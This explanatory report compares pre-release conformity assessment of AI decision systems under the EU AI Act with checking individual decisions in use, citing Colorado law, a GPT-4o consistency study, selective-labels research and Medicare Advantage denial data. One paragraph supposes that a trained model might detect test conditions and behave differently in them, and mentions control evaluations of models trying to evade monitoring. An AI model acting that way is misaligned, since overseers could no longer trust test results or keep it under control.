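# Checking AI decisions in use: why verifying them one by one at high volume is harder than checking a system before release

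## Who has to check an AI decision, and what does checking mean?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, which claims to pay and which job applicants to interview. Often the system comes from an outside supplier, which tests it before selling it and can show good results over thousands of test cases. But the bank or insurer has to answer to each person for that person's outcome, and an average over thousands of cases does not show whether a particular refusal was right. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the European Union's general law on AI, says rules are needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which can make it hard to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring or in a claim for public benefits.

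### Providers, deployers and decisions

A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from the AI Act. The full definitions are in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A decision is one output or action of the system that affects a particular case.

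A bank licenses a scoring model from a software company. The model scores each loan application, and the bank's software refuses every applicant who scores below a cut-off. The software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the decision is the refusal one applicant receives.

An insurer uses a system that reads a claim for a flooded kitchen, compares it with the policy and recommends paying half. Even if a claims handler then clicks "accept", the recommendation still counts as a decision, because it shaped what the claimant got.

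An online shop runs an agent, a system built on a language model that can operate other software as well as write text. A customer writes that a parcel never came, and the agent refunds €60. The decision here is an action, and the money has gone before anyone at the shop reads the conversation.

One company can be both provider and deployer. In the AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own scoring model and runs it under its own name has both roles. A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system it bought, for instance by putting its own name on the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, specifies that the original supplier will then generally have to give the new provider documentation, technical access and an account of the known failure modes.

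### A lender with a million decisions

Suppose a lender uses an AI system bought from a vendor to decide 1,000,000 loan applications a year, and 1% of the decisions are wrong. Both figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

An error rate of 1% on 1,000,000 decisions a year means 10,000 wrong decisions, or on average about 27 of the roughly 2,740 made each day. Some are refusals of people who should have had the loan, and others are approvals that the lender's own rules should have ruled out. The lender can't tell whether a decision is right just by looking at it. A "wrong" credit decision is also hard to define, but even if every application had one clear right answer, the lender would still have to find the 10,000 wrong ones.

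### Assessing, monitoring and verifying

People use "checking" to mean at least three activities, and a good result in one does not rule out a bad result in another.

Assessment before release covers the system and its documentation. The provider of the lender's system might run it on past applications, compare the results with known outcomes, and report its accuracy and weaknesses. The AI Act has a formal version of this for high-risk systems, called the conformity assessment. Either way, the findings concern one version of the system on one set of test cases, which includes none of the lender's next million applications.

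Monitoring is any measurement of a system in use. The lender might track its weekly approval rate, the share of applications with no income figure, or complaints per thousand refusals. These numbers are easy to collect and reveal some failures. If approvals fall from 70% to 55% the night after a software update, someone will investigate. But if the 10,000 errors consist of 5,000 wrongful refusals and 5,000 wrongful approvals, the approval rate will be the same as if there had been no errors.

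Runtime verification means checking individual decisions against stated requirements while the system is in use, before they take effect or soon after. To reach a verdict on one application, a reviewer or software checks whether the income figure matches the payslip, whether the system applied the lender's limit on existing debt, and whether the stated reason for refusal fits the file. Timing matters more for some decisions than for others. The lender can reverse a wrongful refusal a week later, though with some harm done in between, but the shop that checks its agent's refunds the next morning has to ask customers to return money refunded by mistake.

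Monitoring and verification are easy to confuse because they can use the same data. A dashboard that uses the log of every decision is still a form of monitoring if it produces only a rate. A team that judges 500 out of a million decisions individually verifies those 500, but doesn't establish whether any particular one of the other 999,500 was correct.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

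The Act's duties for deployers apply to high-risk systems. These are mainly of two kinds: systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or sorting job applicants, and systems in products under the EU product laws listed in its Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Commission's *Article 26* page has the text of the duties. The deployer must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions, and take technical and organisational measures to make sure of that
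- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- see that the input data, where it controls them, are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the operation of the system on the basis of the instructions, and where relevant pass information to the provider, which has its own monitoring duty under Article 72
- keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for at least six months
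- inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed
- report any serious incident it has identified at once, to the provider first
- tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make decisions about them, or to help make them.

The list includes a duty to monitor but no general duty to verify every decision. The deployer must monitor "the operation of the high-risk AI system", and a set of well-chosen aggregate figures could satisfy that wording. Much then depends on the provider's instructions. If they require a person to confirm each refusal, the lender is legally obliged to have that done. If they recommend a monthly accuracy report, Article 26 adds little beyond that. Banks and other regulated financial institutions instead meet the monitoring duty by complying with the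 governance rules of financial services law.

Another paragraph of Article 26 makes it harder to read a duty to verify into the word "monitor". Police who use biometric identification on stored footage to search for a suspect generally need authorisation, must document each use, and may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Legislators wrote down these controls on each case for police but wrote nothing comparable for credit.

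The reporting duty can apply to a single decision. The Act's definition of a serious incident, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. One loan refusal based on the applicant's ethnic origin could qualify. But the duty to report begins only once the deployer has identified the incident. Article 26 doesn't set a minimum number of decisions to review, and a lender that reviews few will identify few incidents.

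Article 14, on human oversight, is primarily a design requirement. The provider must build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Oversight measures must fit the risk, so a high-stakes use may need closer attention than a minor one.

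These are powers and abilities, and an overseer can have all of them while looking at only one refusal in a thousand. Remote biometric identification is again the exception, because two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though some police, migration and border uses are exempt. For the lender, Article 14 guarantees that somebody can overturn a refusal, but it leaves open how often somebody should try and whether people are any good at it.

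None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were late, so the amending regulation moved the dates. The rules will now apply to Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not plan on a further delay.

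A large exemption also covers high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the rules start to apply. The rules apply to them only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that adopts a scoring model in 2026 and leaves its design alone could therefore still be outside Article 26 in 2028.

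### A duty tied to the single decision: Colorado

Colorado takes a different approach, in which the duty begins when a decision goes against someone. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in fields such as lending, insurance, employment and housing. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it. If the person then asks, the deployer must explain how to correct wrong personal data and, to the extent commercially reasonable, offer "meaningful human review". The deployer must also keep records for three years.

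The statute defines meaningful human review in detail. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to change or override the decision. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which for a loan would presumably include payslips and bank statements. She also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, and she may not default to that output. This is runtime verification in the full sense, because one person re-examines one decision soon after it took effect.

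Colorado's statute has no general exception to these duties for companies whose staff review each output before the final decision, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes draft rules under which whoever makes the decision keeps the deployer's duties even when a third party runs the tool.

The Colorado law is not yet settled in practice. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader AI act that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reported on 26 October that the attorney general was still writing the detailed rules and that a federal court order temporarily barred him from starting enforcement. Private individuals cannot sue under the statute, so no one can enforce its duties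 while that bar lasts. In mid-November, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner still gave 1 January as the law's effective date.

The two laws treat the three cases from the start of this section quite differently.

| Decision | EU AI Act, Article 26 | Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses a loan | Applies from 2 December 2027, because assessing creditworthiness is an Annex III use | Applies from 1 January 2027, with human review on request |
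| Insurer pays half of a kitchen claim | Does not apply: the insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Claims decisions are covered, but insurers subject to the state's own insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant |
| Shop's agent issues or refuses a refund | Does not apply: ordinary retail refunds are not an Annex III use | Does not apply: ordinary retail is not a covered field |

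Colorado's approach would reveal some of the lender's 10,000 wrong decisions and miss others. Only an adverse outcome gives a right to review. If half of the errors are wrongful approvals, those 5,000 borrowers have no such right and little reason to complain. The 5,000 people whom the lender wrongly refused can ask for a review, but many may not know that anything went wrong, and people whom it rightly refused can ask too. Which files the reviewers see would therefore depend on who objects. The phrase "commercially reasonable" also gives a lender with a very large number of requests some room to argue that it cannot review them all.

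## What does a provider's compliance check establish?

The vendor of the lender's scoring model must complete the AI Act's conformity assessment before selling the model in the EU. AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervision agency, explains the procedure in a guide for providers. The provider is responsible for the assessment even if another company designed the model. The requirements behind the assessment apply from the same dates as the deployer's duties.

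### The assessment, step by step

Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set out the requirements. The provider needs a risk management process, suitable training and testing data, a technical file, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer, a design that people can oversee, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The evidence is the technical file, which describes how the provider designed the system and how the system works. The file must be clear enough for an authority to judge compliance from it. It also contains the provider's plan for monitoring the system after release.

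The provider must then test the system. According to *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI assurance in public services (Yorke, 2026), the provider must set metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance, and they must suit the system's purpose. For example, the vendor might take 10,000 past applications whose right answers it knows and decide beforehand that the model may get no more than 1% of them wrong. The Act sets quality criteria for the test data but leaves the provider important choices about what to measure and where to set the thresholds.

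Who judges the evidence depends on the type of system. For credit scoring, and for every other Annex III use except biometrics, it is the provider itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Act calls this route internal control. AESIA divides it into three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing and testing AI, contains everything Article 17 requires.
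2. It examines the technical file to see whether the system meets the requirements. This can involve further trials as well as reading.
3. It verifies that the actual design process and the monitoring after release match what the file describes.

Once the provider has done all three, AESIA regards the assessment as passed. The provider must document the procedure and show the record to the authorities if they ask. So the lender's vendor can truthfully announce that its model has passed the EU's conformity assessment even if nobody outside the company has looked at it. The Commission can later require assessment by an outside body for these uses.

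Some systems need a notified body, an organisation that a public authority has designated to assess products. A provider of biometric systems may use internal control only if it has fully applied official technical standards or the Commission's specifications. AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Lifts always need a notified body, but only some medical devices do.

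A notified body can examine a system much more closely than a customer could. It reads the technical file and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more tests or run its own. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. If the system complies, the body issues a certificate and then periodically audits the provider's quality management. This takes time; AESIA reports that approving a medical device in Spain has taken about 6 to 12 months on average, and more recently up to 18.

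With either route, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the system. AESIA describes the marking as an indicator of conformity, though not proof of it.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. But if a system goes on learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file do not count as substantial. A vendor whose scoring model keeps learning from new repayment data could operate for years on its first assessment, as long as the changes stay within what the vendor described.

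Some systems may never go through the procedure. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption for older systems covers whole product lines. A vendor that made one lawful sale of a model before the start date can keep selling that model, unchanged, to new customers without an assessment. A lender that signs a contract in 2029 might buy such a system, so it has reason to ask the vendor for the declaration.

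### What the instructions must tell the deployer

The lender gets the instructions for use and will probably never read the technical file. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the minimum contents of those instructions. The right-hand column below gives invented examples for the scoring model.

| The instructions must cover | What the lender might read |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Consumer loans up to €50,000, no mortgages |
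| Accuracy, its metrics, and known circumstances that may affect it | 99% of test decisions right, fewer for applicants with irregular income |
| Foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Postcodes can act as a stand-in for ethnic origin |
| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Separate error rates for applicants under 25 |
| Specifications for input data, when appropriate | Income must be monthly and after tax |
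| Changes determined in advance | Retraining each quarter on new repayment data |
| Human oversight measures | Staff read the file if a score is within five points of the cut-off |
| Maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret logs | Install updates within 30 days |

With good instructions, the lender would know not to use the model for mortgages and could send applicants with irregular income to its staff. But the accuracy figure is an average over the vendor's test cases, so the lender can rely on it only if its own applicants resemble those cases.

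### Why this check is easier to organise

The vendor examines one version of one system, with a finite file to read and a finite set of tests to run. It has reference answers for the test cases because it chose cases that had them. If a result looks odd, its engineers can spend a week finding out why without keeping a loan applicant waiting. The lender receives new applications every day and has no reference answers for them.

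Cost is the other big difference. Suppose that an assessment costs the vendor €500,000, and that 50 lenders each use the model for a million decisions a year. The assessment then costs one cent per decision in the first year. If checking a single decision costs €2, each lender would pay €2 million a year to check all of its decisions, and the 50 together would pay €100 million. These amounts are invented, and a real assessment might cost several times more or less. But if the number of decisions doubles, the assessment's cost per decision halves, while checking each decision still costs €2 unless the lender finds a cheaper method. The vendor has to pay again when it substantially modifies the system, but that expense depends on how many versions it releases.

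### What overall accuracy can hide

Yorke tested how much an accuracy figure reveals about individual cases, using 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked the UK prime minister between 1997 and 2008. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics. Human coders had already done the same, and their labels served as the reference answers. Yorke compared eight reasonable configurations of the model. For example, one left out the worked examples, and another asked for reasoning before the answer.

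Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3% across the configurations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete results (24.3%) received different topics depending on the configuration. For 215 of these, some configurations matched the human coders' topic and others did not.

The same thing could happen at the lender. Suppose two settings of the scoring model are each wrong on 1% of a million applications. The test report would give 99% accuracy for both, whether or not they make the same mistakes. The lender's choice between them doesn't affect applicants if the 10,000 mistakes are the same, but if none overlap, 20,000 people get a different answer depending on a choice they will never hear about.

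Yorke also ran one configuration five times without changing anything. The temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, was set to zero, but 65 of the 1,200 questions (5.4%) still changed topic at least once. This result matters more for systems built on language models, such as the insurer's claims reader or the shop's refund agent, than for conventional scoring formulas, which return the same score for the same inputs.

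The choice of test cases can also raise the accuracy figure without any change to the system. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%. On 191 of those questions, the topic all eight chose differed from the one the human coders had given. Agreement between several versions of one model is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

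Even the amount of human review depended on the configuration. Yorke applied a hypothetical rule that sent every output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. At a million decisions a year, people would have to review between 9,000 and 410,000 files. Part of the spread may come from how Yorke extracted the score, because in configurations with reasoning the score could refer to a point before the final answer.

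This was one task with one ageing model, and the percentages will not carry over to credit decisions. The reference answers are also debatable. One question asked for help for a women's refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five configurations filed it under law and crime, but three configurations chose social welfare, which was also defensible. Still, the test shows that systems with nearly equal accuracy can treat many individuals differently, and that finding does carry over.

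Yorke read 37 UK and EU documents on how to check AI in public services. The EU's AI Act requires consistent performance, but the provisions Yorke examined do not prescribe a measure of how often repeated runs must agree. Guidance from the UK's audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. Neither the Act's provisions nor the guidance consistently calls for reporting changed answers, shared errors or excluded cases. Yorke does not conclude from this that a conformity assessment without such reporting would satisfy the Act.

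### Cases and settings that the tests did not cover

An average also depends on the mix of cases. Yorke's sample included 60 questions about public lands. The eight configurations gave these questions 480 topic labels, 440 of which disagreed with the human coders. An office that dealt mainly with such questions would get about 8% accuracy from a system that scored around 70% in testing. A lender that specialises in the self-employed could have a milder version of the problem if the vendor tested mostly on people with salaries.

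The vendor's tests also cover only the vendor's product. The lender sets the cut-off, connects its own databases and decides what happens after the model returns a score. If the lender's software passes on yearly income where the model expects monthly income, the model will work as tested, but the lender will approve people who cannot afford the loan. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that an AI system in use is rarely a single model, and that failures can come from data collection or from the way the parts fit together. They add that after release the cases change, users adapt to the system, and people find uses that nobody planned for. Their example of an unplanned use is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that users quickly steered into posting abuse. Their position paper does not measure how often this happens, but it is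 hard to see how a test before release could rule it out.

A system can also meet one reasonable standard and fail another. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, people rated high-risk who did not reoffend, and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. A provider that tests honestly but reports only one such measure may still leave the deployer with a system that many people would call unfair.

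### Failures too rare to show up in testing

The test report misses some failures because the vendor ran too few tests. If a failure has probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the vendor's 10,000 tests and the lender's 1,000,000 decisions.

| Probability of the failure | Chance that it appears in 10,000 tests | Expected number in 1,000,000 decisions |
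|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 |

A fault with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per decision might make the model confuse two applicants with the same name and date of birth. The vendor has about a 90% chance of never seeing it in 10,000 test cases. The lender should expect ten cases a year, and 50 lenders with the same model should expect 500 between them. If the fault appears once in testing, the vendor will record a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and probably overestimate the true rate tenfold.

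More tests would raise the chance of seeing this fault, but the vendor would need roughly 300,000, each with a reference answer, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Testers can do better by deliberately looking for faults. If the model always confuses applicants who share a name and date of birth, a single test with two such applicants will expose the fault, but somebody has to think of that test first. The table applies to a vendor that instead draws ordinary cases at random, and only if those cases resemble the lender's. If they don't, a fault that was rare in testing may be common in use.

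### Why provider checks are hard too

The provider's job is still not simple, partly because the harmonised standards are late. These standards are meant to turn terms like "appropriate accuracy" into something a company can test for, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Until they exist, the vendor of a credit model must decide for itself what is accurate enough, and a provider of biometric systems cannot use internal control unless the Commission issues specifications instead.

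It can even be unclear whether a product counts as high-risk. Legal 500 noted on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not adopted its final guidelines on classification. Under the draft guidelines, a provider could not avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its marketing promoted them.

General-purpose systems are harder still to assess, because a test has to be designed for a particular purpose. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of a model that teachers use to plan lessons and programmers use to write software. A score averaged over both groups doesn't show much about how well the model works for either. If the lender's vendor builds its product on somebody else's language model, it knows what purpose to test for but didn't make the most important component. The amended Act therefore requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier specifies the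 information, technical access and help it will give. This should make the vendor's assessment better informed, but it doesn't provide tests for credit decisions.

Finally, a test is only useful if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a reminder that companies can engineer their results. The cars' software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted. A trained model might do something similar without anyone having programmed it to, if it picks up on cues that distinguish test cases from real ones. In control evaluations, a line of research the paper cites, researchers simulate a model that is actively trying to get past its monitoring and measure whether the safeguards still hold.

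## How could anyone tell that a single decision was wrong?

To find any of its 10,000 wrong decisions, the lender needs reference answers, which specialists call ground truth. The vendor has these for its test cases, but the lender has none for new applications. "The right answer" could also mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of a right decision

A decision can be right because it followed the rules, because it matched what happened later, or because a competent person with the same file would have made it.

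Suppose a self-employed plumber asks the lender for €10,000. The lender's policy is to refuse anyone whose monthly debt payments, including the new loan, would exceed 40% of income, but loan officers may make exceptions. The plumber earns €2,500 a month and would pay €1,050 towards debts, which is 42%, so the system refuses. A loan officer reading the file would approve the loan, because €250 of the monthly payments goes to a car loan that ends next month, and the ratio will then fall to 32%. The plumber gets the same loan from another bank, then breaks her wrist and stops paying.

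| Meaning of "right" | Was the refusal right? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It followed the rules | Yes | 42% is above the 40% limit |
| It matched the later outcome | Yes | The plumber defaulted |
| A competent person would have made it | No | The car loan was about to end |

If she doesn't break her wrist, she repays the loan and the middle answer becomes "no", although nothing in the file has changed. The answer about the rules can change too. If she really earns €2,800 and the lender's database is out of date, the true ratio is 37.5%. In that case the refusal broke the policy, even though the software applied the rules correctly to the figures it had.

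Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. An auditor may want to know whether the lender followed its policy, while the lender's finance department cares about defaults. The human review that Colorado's law requires comes closest to using a competent person's judgement as the standard. The lender could therefore count its wrong decisions in three ways and get three different totals. Software can check an exact policy rule such as the 40% limit, but checking for "stable income" takes judgement.

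### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A default can take months or years to happen. With a five-year loan, the lender won't be certain that the borrower has repaid it until the term ends. A vendor that retrains its model every quarter will have released 20 versions by then. A missed first payment is a much earlier warning, but it doesn't identify borrowers who get into trouble in the third year.

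A lender usually can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If the lender approves 70% of its million applications, it refuses 300,000. Suppose that 5,000 of these refusals are wrong. The lender has no repayment record for any of the 300,000, so it can't use repayment to find the 5,000. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that repayment records are also missing for approved applicants who didn't accept the loan terms.

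Lakkaraju and colleagues described this in 2017 as *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is a recorded outcome, and the labels are selective because earlier decisions determine which cases have one. Their example is bail in the United States, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive outside criminal justice too, especially where decisions screen people in or out. An employer, for example, doesn't find out how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

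The outcomes of approved people are a poor guide to how rejected people would have done. For example, a judge may notice things in court that the file doesn't mention, and release the defendants who seem reliable. Released defendants will then do better than jailed defendants with the same record would have done. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

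Researchers can still estimate error rates under certain assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two for its exact estimates. For the lender, "missing at random" means that, among applicants with the same recorded data, those approved would be as likely to repay as those rejected. "Overlap" means that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. An automated lender may come closer to meeting the first assumption than a judge does, because its software sees only recorded data. But a strict cut-off violates overlap, because nobody who scores below it gets a loan.

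Without such assumptions, the lender can only calculate a range. Suppose 3% of the 700,000 approved applicants default, which is 21,000 people. If the lender had approved everyone, between 21,000 and 321,000 people would have defaulted, or 2.1% to 32.1% of all applicants. If it assumes that refused applicants would default one to five times as often as approved ones, the range narrows to 3.0% to 6.6%. *Robust Design and Evaluation* develops more refined bounds for measuring how well an algorithm performs. But even a narrow range describes the refused applicants only as a group, so the lender still wouldn't know whether a particular one would have repaid.

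Lakkaraju and colleagues found another way to make the comparison when several people decide similar cases. They start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, who might release 90%. The algorithm ranks these defendants by risk, and the researchers remove the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, say 80%. They can then compare the failure rate of those who remain with that of the defendants the stricter judge released, because everyone in both groups was released and has a known outcome. This works only if the judges see a similar mix of cases. A lender with one model and one cut-off has no lenient decision-maker to start from, unless it used a lower cut-off in the past.

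Some researchers fill in the missing outcomes instead. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that assumes a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. That may be reasonable for an applicant with no income and large debts. But if all the loan officers distrust self-employed people and reject them, the method treats this shared prejudice as the correct answer.

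### Errors that exist only in groups

Suppose the model estimates a borrower's risk of default at 7%, the lender approves her, and she defaults. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because about seven in every 100 borrowers with a true risk of 7% will default. Repayment wouldn't have proved it right either, since she would probably have repaid even if her true risk had been 3% or 15%.

The lender can test the forecast only on many loans with the same predicted risk. The range in the table is about two standard deviations either side of the expected number, which covers roughly 95% of cases if borrowers default independently.

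| Loans with a 7% forecast | Expected defaults if the true risk is 7% | Usual range | Expected defaults if the true risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 2 to 12 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 54 to 86 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 700 | 649 to 751 | 1,000 |

With 100 loans, the lender can't reliably tell a 7% risk from a 10% risk. With 1,000 it usually can, although a recession would make many borrowers default together and widen the range of likely default rates. A forecast can also be right on average but wrong for every borrower. If 500 borrowers have a 2% risk and another 500 have a 12% risk, a forecast of 7% for all of them will pass the test.

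A difference in refusal rates also appears only across many decisions. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups and refuses 3,000 from one and 4,000 from the other. The gap may justify an investigation, but nobody can pick out the 1,000 "extra" refusals from the 4,000. Differences in income might explain part of the gap.

A single refusal can still be discriminatory. If the lender changes only the applicant's ethnic origin in the file and the model then approves the loan, the original decision was faulty. This test won't catch a model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnic origin. A team could review all million files one by one and still miss both the miscalibrated forecast and the gap in refusals, unless it also added up the results.

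### When experts decide again

Where there is no outcome to wait for, an organisation can ask experts to decide the case again. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, shows how much work this takes. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, can choose. The plans often require prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

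Investigators drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Removing 70 ineligible cases left 430. Specialists in medical coding and billing could settle 268 of these from the administrative rules alone. The other 162 also needed a physician to read the medical records. If the physician thought the treatment necessary, or wanted advice, a panel of three physicians discussed the case until they agreed. The report came out almost three years after the decisions.

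The inspectors estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In one case, an insurer refused a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome a $112 walker because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians concluded from the file that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

When the reviewers disagreed with an insurer, it was not always clear whether the insurer had broken the rules. One insurer refused a CT scan because its own criteria called for an X-ray first. The reviewers found the scan medically necessary, and Medicare's rule on CT scans does not generally require other tests first. But insurers may add their own criteria if these do not contradict Medicare's rules, and the official guidance was too vague for the inspectors to tell whether this refusal was allowed.

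The procedure could also have missed some wrong denials. A physician who disagreed with the insurer had to consult the panel, but one who agreed could close the case alone. The panel could therefore correct a physician who was too generous to the patient, but might never see a case where the physician was too strict. The reviewers may also have been influenced by knowing that the insurer had refused every request in the sample.

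Experts also disagree with each other. In a working paper on US criminal justice, the economist Mullainathan notes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. Behavioural scientists call this noise. If a second loan officer would have approved the plumber, the refusal may be a mistake, or the system may have happened to follow a stricter officer's standards.

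### What appeals reveal

Appeals provide second decisions without anyone having to draw a sample, but the share overturned is not an error rate for all decisions. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so one that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

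For the share of denials that people appeal, the latest data are from 2024, in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They cover the whole Medicare Advantage market, while the 2025 figures cover six large insurers with 69% of its members, so the two years are not directly comparable. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, at least partly. In approximate numbers:

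| What happened to the denial | Number | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 3,630,000 | 88.5% |
| Appeal, insurer overturned the denial | 380,000 | 9.3% |
| Appeal, insurer upheld the denial | 91,000 | 2.2% |

The number of wrong denials would be 3.3 million if 80.7% were the error rate, but 380,000 if only the overturned denials were wrong. The first estimate is almost nine times the second, and there is no good reason to accept either.

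The higher estimate assumes that people who appeal have the same kinds of cases as people who don't. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases, more at stake or more help. Many patients don't know that they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). The newspaper describes Amy Smith, a teacher with bile duct cancer, whose insurer refused a liver transplant several times. The insurer agreed after a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters took up her case. If she had given up earlier, her case would have counted as a denial that the insurer upheld. The insurer did not address the newspaper's questions about her case.

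In the lower estimate, every denial overturned on appeal counts as wrong and every other denial counts as right. But KFF notes that a patient may win an appeal because the doctor has sent a document that was missing from the first request. In that case, the insurer's original denial could have been correct given the file it had.

The appeals process may affect how many denials are overturned. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, but 47% in Medicaid managed care, the private plans within the public programme for people on low incomes. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial the insurer upholds. The inspectors have suggested that this may encourage insurers to look more closely at the first appeal. The higher rate in Medicare Advantage could therefore reflect better review rather than worse original decisions.

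In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those. The experts who reviewed the inspectors' random sample from that year looked at denials whether or not anyone had appealed, and estimated that 13% of the denied requests met the coverage rules. Advisory Board (2022), a health care research firm, reports that insurers reversed about 3% of the prior authorization denials in the study, so they can have corrected at most about a quarter of the mistaken ones.

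In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over its use of AI to decide on care for elderly people. Their *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the model has a "90% error rate". According to BenefitsPRO (2023), the figure comes from the share of denials that federal administrative law judges reverse on appeal. It therefore measures how often people who took their case to a judge succeeded, and is weak evidence about everyone else. The company said that the suit had no merit. The case was still open in September 2026, when UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and the 90% figure remains an allegation.

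KFF's figures do not separate decisions by AI from decisions by staff. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI. Even with those reports, appeals, like the reviews under Colorado's law, would reveal almost nothing about wrongful approvals.

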